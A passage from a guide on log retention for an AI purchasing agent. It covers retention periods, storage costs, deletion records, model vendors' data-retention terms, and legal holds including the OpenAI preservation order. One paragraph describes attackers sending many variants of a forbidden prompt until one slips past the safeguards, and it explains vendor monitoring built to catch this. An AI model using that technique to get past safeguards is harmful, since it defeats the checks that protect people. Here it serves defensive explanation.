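Only the first line is a legal duty, so the company has to justify the other periods itself.

Internal audit reviews the agent once or twice a year, so an entry about a changed date can be almost a year old before anyone asks about it. A twelve-month retention period covers that delay and is also the longest the French data-protection authority recommends for most logs. The period runs from the end of the month because the company deletes a whole month's hash chain at once. An entry from 1 October therefore stays for nearly 13 months, and the company should note this in the schedule.

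Approval records need to be kept as long as the records of the changes they allowed. If the company deleted approvals after six months, an auditor who found a 14-day date change from eight months ago couldn't tell whether a buyer had agreed to it. Approvals still belong in a separate class because they show how fast each buyer works. The works council may accept a twelve-month period more easily if only auditors and investigators can open them.

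The retention period for the content store depends on how late an investigation is likely to start. The confusion between the seals and the motor shafts came to light after 41 days, and Services Australia heard about the access to its Medicare portal after 83. A period of 180 days allows for delays like these and leaves time for the investigation itself. Before the software deletes an email from the content store, it has to confirm that the mail archive still has the original. Otherwise, the company could destroy its only copy of a business letter that is less than a year old.

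Model reasoning has the shortest retention period, ninety days, because it is weak evidence and may contain remarks about people. That length is a judgement, and an engineer who still finds new faults in two-month-old reasoning could argue for a longer one. Keeping security events for twelve months is also a compromise. In the case that SAP's Boch described, attackers had used the customer's system for at least a year, so twelve months of logs might not have included their first login. But keeping employees' login times for much longer would be harder to justify.

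The schedule has to change when the agent's job changes. Entries about price changes would need to be kept for about 15 months. If the agent took on a high-risk task such as rating workers, a 180-day retention period would be slightly too short for its automatic log.

### How much storage the schedule needs

Suppose each of the 10,000 daily events produces 4 KB of metadata and 60 KB of content. Both sizes are invented, and the metadata figure is fairly generous, since Bindschaedler and colleagues needed only 512 bytes for a protected event.

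| | Per day | Per year | Stored at any time under the schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 10,000 × 4 KB = 40 MB | 14.6 GB | Up to 15.8 GB |
| Content | 10,000 × 60 KB = 600 MB | 219 GB | 180 × 600 MB = 108 GB |

All the data fits on a cheap laptop. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 108 GB of content costs about 26 euros a year. Keeping the content for six years would raise the volume to 1,314 GB and the cost to about 315 euros a year. A lawyer could easily charge the extra 289 euros for an hour or two of advice.

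However, the longer period would make a theft much more damaging and an access request much more work. A thief who copied the content store would get the text of 72,000 runs under the 180-day rule and 876,000 under the six-year rule. The company would also have to search twelve times as much correspondence whenever a supplier's clerk asked what it held about her. At this scale, privacy and the risk of theft are much stronger reasons to limit retention than the cost of storage.

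Cost can still matter for products that index logs for fast searching, since these often charge much more per gigabyte than plain storage. The company can index only the metadata, which is also better for privacy.

### Deleting automatically and proving it

On 1 November 2027, the deletion program reaches the chain for October 2026, which should contain 310,000 entries. It checks for entries under a legal hold, deletes the rest, and tries to read back a few of the deleted entries. It then writes a deletion record with the class, the dates covered, the number of entries deleted, the version of the schedule and any exceptions. If the record shows 290,000 deletions and no exceptions, someone has to find out what happened to the other 20,000.

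The deletion record must not repeat what the program deleted. A line such as "deleted the clerk's email about the operator in hospital" would keep the information that the deletion was meant to remove. If the record contains only counts and dates, the company can keep it for several years without much risk to anyone's privacy.

Backups extend every retention period. The content of the run on 6 October 2026 expires on 4 April 2027, but if the company keeps backups for 35 days, the last copy disappears on 9 May. The schedule should give both dates. If an administrator restores an old backup between those dates, the deleted emails come back, so the deletion program has to run again before anyone uses the restored system.

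The schedule also needs protection. An administrator who can change "12 months" to "1 day" can erase the log without breaking into it. Two people should therefore have to approve a shorter period, and the program should wait a week before applying it.

### The model vendor's copy

Every time the agent asks the model for its next step, its software sends the model vendor text from the supplier's email. The vendor's retention terms depend on the model and on the interface, and they change often. In November 2026, the published terms of two large vendors were as follows:

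| Service | What the vendor keeps by default | Zero retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Responses interface | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days, stored responses for at least 30 | With OpenAI's approval |
| OpenAI, agents interface | Monitoring logs for 30 days, the agent's stored data until the customer deletes it | Not available |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Temporarily, for eligible customers |
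| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Not offered |

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor processes a prompt without storing it. OpenAI can keep its monitoring logs longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Its overview table seems to show that the Responses interface stores no data for the customer, and only the notes below it mention the 30 days. OpenAI also warns that interfaces not covered by zero retention may store data even when the customer has switched zero retention on. Data the agent sends to a third party's MCP server falls under that party's terms.

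OpenAI and Anthropic can both withdraw zero retention. OpenAI can exclude particular models for particular customers after written notice. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits its temporary option to customers' own internal applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and Anthropic may change or end the arrangement. A company that uses a model through another provider also needs to read that provider's terms. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, if a customer uses the model through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with that provider.

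#### The dispute over Anthropic's 30 days

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Fable 5. The rule changed nothing for most customers, but it ended zero retention for anyone who wanted the new model. Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a provider that deletes each request can't detect the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each access.

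Microsoft promptly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cited Reuters and The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported that Microsoft was concerned employees might accidentally share customer data or company details, and that a rival could see them if Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation. The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was offering the model to its own business customers at the same time. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since those customers can weigh the risk themselves and most of them don't compete with Anthropic.

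Anthropic's technical argument seems sound. OpenAI had a commercial reason to reject it, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' policies. Yet OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Microsoft's objection was about who holds the data, and a vendor can address it without giving up monitoring.

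Both vendors have since moved in that direction. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls. Automated systems examine the content there, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company designed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from the autumn of 2026. The customer receives the alerts and can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own keys. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

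"Zero retention" of this kind creates one more copy, which the company is now responsible for. The monitoring store needs its own line in the retention schedule, an owner and a deletion date. It also needs staff because the customer now has to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

#### Why this copy can't be the audit record

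The vendor keeps its copy to detect misuse of the model, and usually deletes it long before an audit. With 30-day retention, the record of the 6 October run is deleted on 5 November. Customers generally can't search the vendor's monitoring logs before then, and with zero retention the vendor has no copy to search.

The copy also includes the ERP system's reply only if the agent's software passed that reply back to the model. A buyer's approval may never reach the model, so the copy may not include it. The vendor cannot confirm that the new date is still in the ERP system.

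A product called an "audit log" doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* covers administrative events, such as a new user, a deleted access key or a changed setting, but not prompts or responses. OpenAI has no fixed retention period for these records and doesn't guarantee their availability, so it tells customers who need them for compliance to export copies. The records are worth exporting because they can show who created a key that a thief later used, but they contain no information about purchase orders.

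### Legal holds and the OpenAI order

A legal hold suspends deletion because a court or an investigator may need the records. In 2025, one hold affected companies that were not involved in the lawsuit that led to it.

The New York Times and other newspapers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for their articles. In January 2025, they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these answers. The court at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but on 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

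OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that a few more wouldn't help the newspapers. But the deleted conversations might differ from the rest. Wang gave the example of a user who gets around a newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete his searches. If enough users did this, a sample of the remaining conversations would show too little infringement. She refused to reconsider the order, although she left open whether the burden was proportionate. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and called her inference about such users permissible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

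The hold depended on the product, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains:

| Affected | Not affected |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| The programming interface without a zero-retention contract | The programming interface with a zero-retention contract |

The order would therefore have covered data from a manufacturer whose agent used OpenAI's ordinary API that summer, and the manufacturer would have been wrong to tell a supplier's clerk that the vendor deletes everything after 30 days. Customers with zero retention were protected because OpenAI had stored none of their data. Asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

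The two sides eventually agreed to end the hold. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to website domains listed by the newspapers, wherever the requests came from.

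AI chat logs can become an issue in court whether a company keeps or deletes them. In January 2026, Judge Stein affirmed that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). The newspapers suing OpenAI later asked for sanctions, claiming that it had destroyed millions of chat histories and hidden its ability to search the data (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI as deception alleged*). OpenAI calls the allegations false, and in August it told the court that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

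#### A hold at the manufacturer

A company normally has to start a hold itself, without waiting for a judge. Suppose the supplier whose motor shafts the agent postponed by mistake announces on 30 November 2026 that it will claim its extra costs. The run took place on 13 October:

| Record of the run | Normal expiry | Can a hold on 30 November still save it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model vendor's copy | 12 November 2026 | No |
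| Model reasoning | 11 January 2027 | Yes |
| Content store | 11 April 2027 | Yes |
| Action metadata | End of October 2027 | Yes |
| Both emails | End of 2032 | Yes |

The hold should name the two orders, the supplier's messages, the run and the configuration in force at the time. It should also cover the exported Microsoft records and any copies on engineers' computers. Jakubowski advises companies to mention AI tools explicitly in their holds, including personal accounts employees use for work. A hold on the entire agent log would be simpler, but it would keep the data of hundreds of uninvolved people until the dispute ends.

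The monthly hash chain slightly complicates a narrow hold, because the company can't recalculate the chain after deleting the other October entries. It can verify the whole chain first, export the relevant entries with a signed statement of the result, and delete the rest on schedule. If the supplier is likely to accuse the company of forgery, keeping all of October's metadata is safer and takes up only about 1.2 GB.

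The company's lawyer should also review the hold every few months and release it in writing when the dispute is over, so that the next run of the deletion program removes whatever has expired.

### Common failures

| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trace store expires before the audit | The auditor asks in March about a run from October, and the monitoring system keeps traces for 30 days | Send the required entries to the agent log as they arise |
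| A licence caps retention | The schedule promises 12 months, but the product deletes after 180 days | Export daily, and check the age of the oldest record |
| Backups outlive deletion | The company tells the clerk that her email is gone, and an administrator restores it | Limit the age of backups, and repeat deletions after a restore |
| The configuration expires before the log | An entry contains a configuration hash that no longer leads anywhere | Tie its expiry to the last entry that uses it |
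| The agent's notes aren't in the inventory | A deleted email survives as a summary in the agent's memory | Record which messages each note came from, and delete it with them |
| A hold covers only the main log | The program deletes the email while the lawyers preserve its message ID | Apply each hold to every copy in the inventory |

The first failure can happen even with products meant for compliance. OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform, a service for enterprise customers, keeps data for 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who need to keep it longer to download the logs continuously. If that download stops in May and nobody notices until an audit in September, most of the records from the months in between are gone.

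The owner of each class can catch many of these faults with a short test every quarter. The owner asks for one record due for deletion in a week and another whose last backup should have expired a week ago. Staff should be able to produce the first within an hour and should find no copy of the second.
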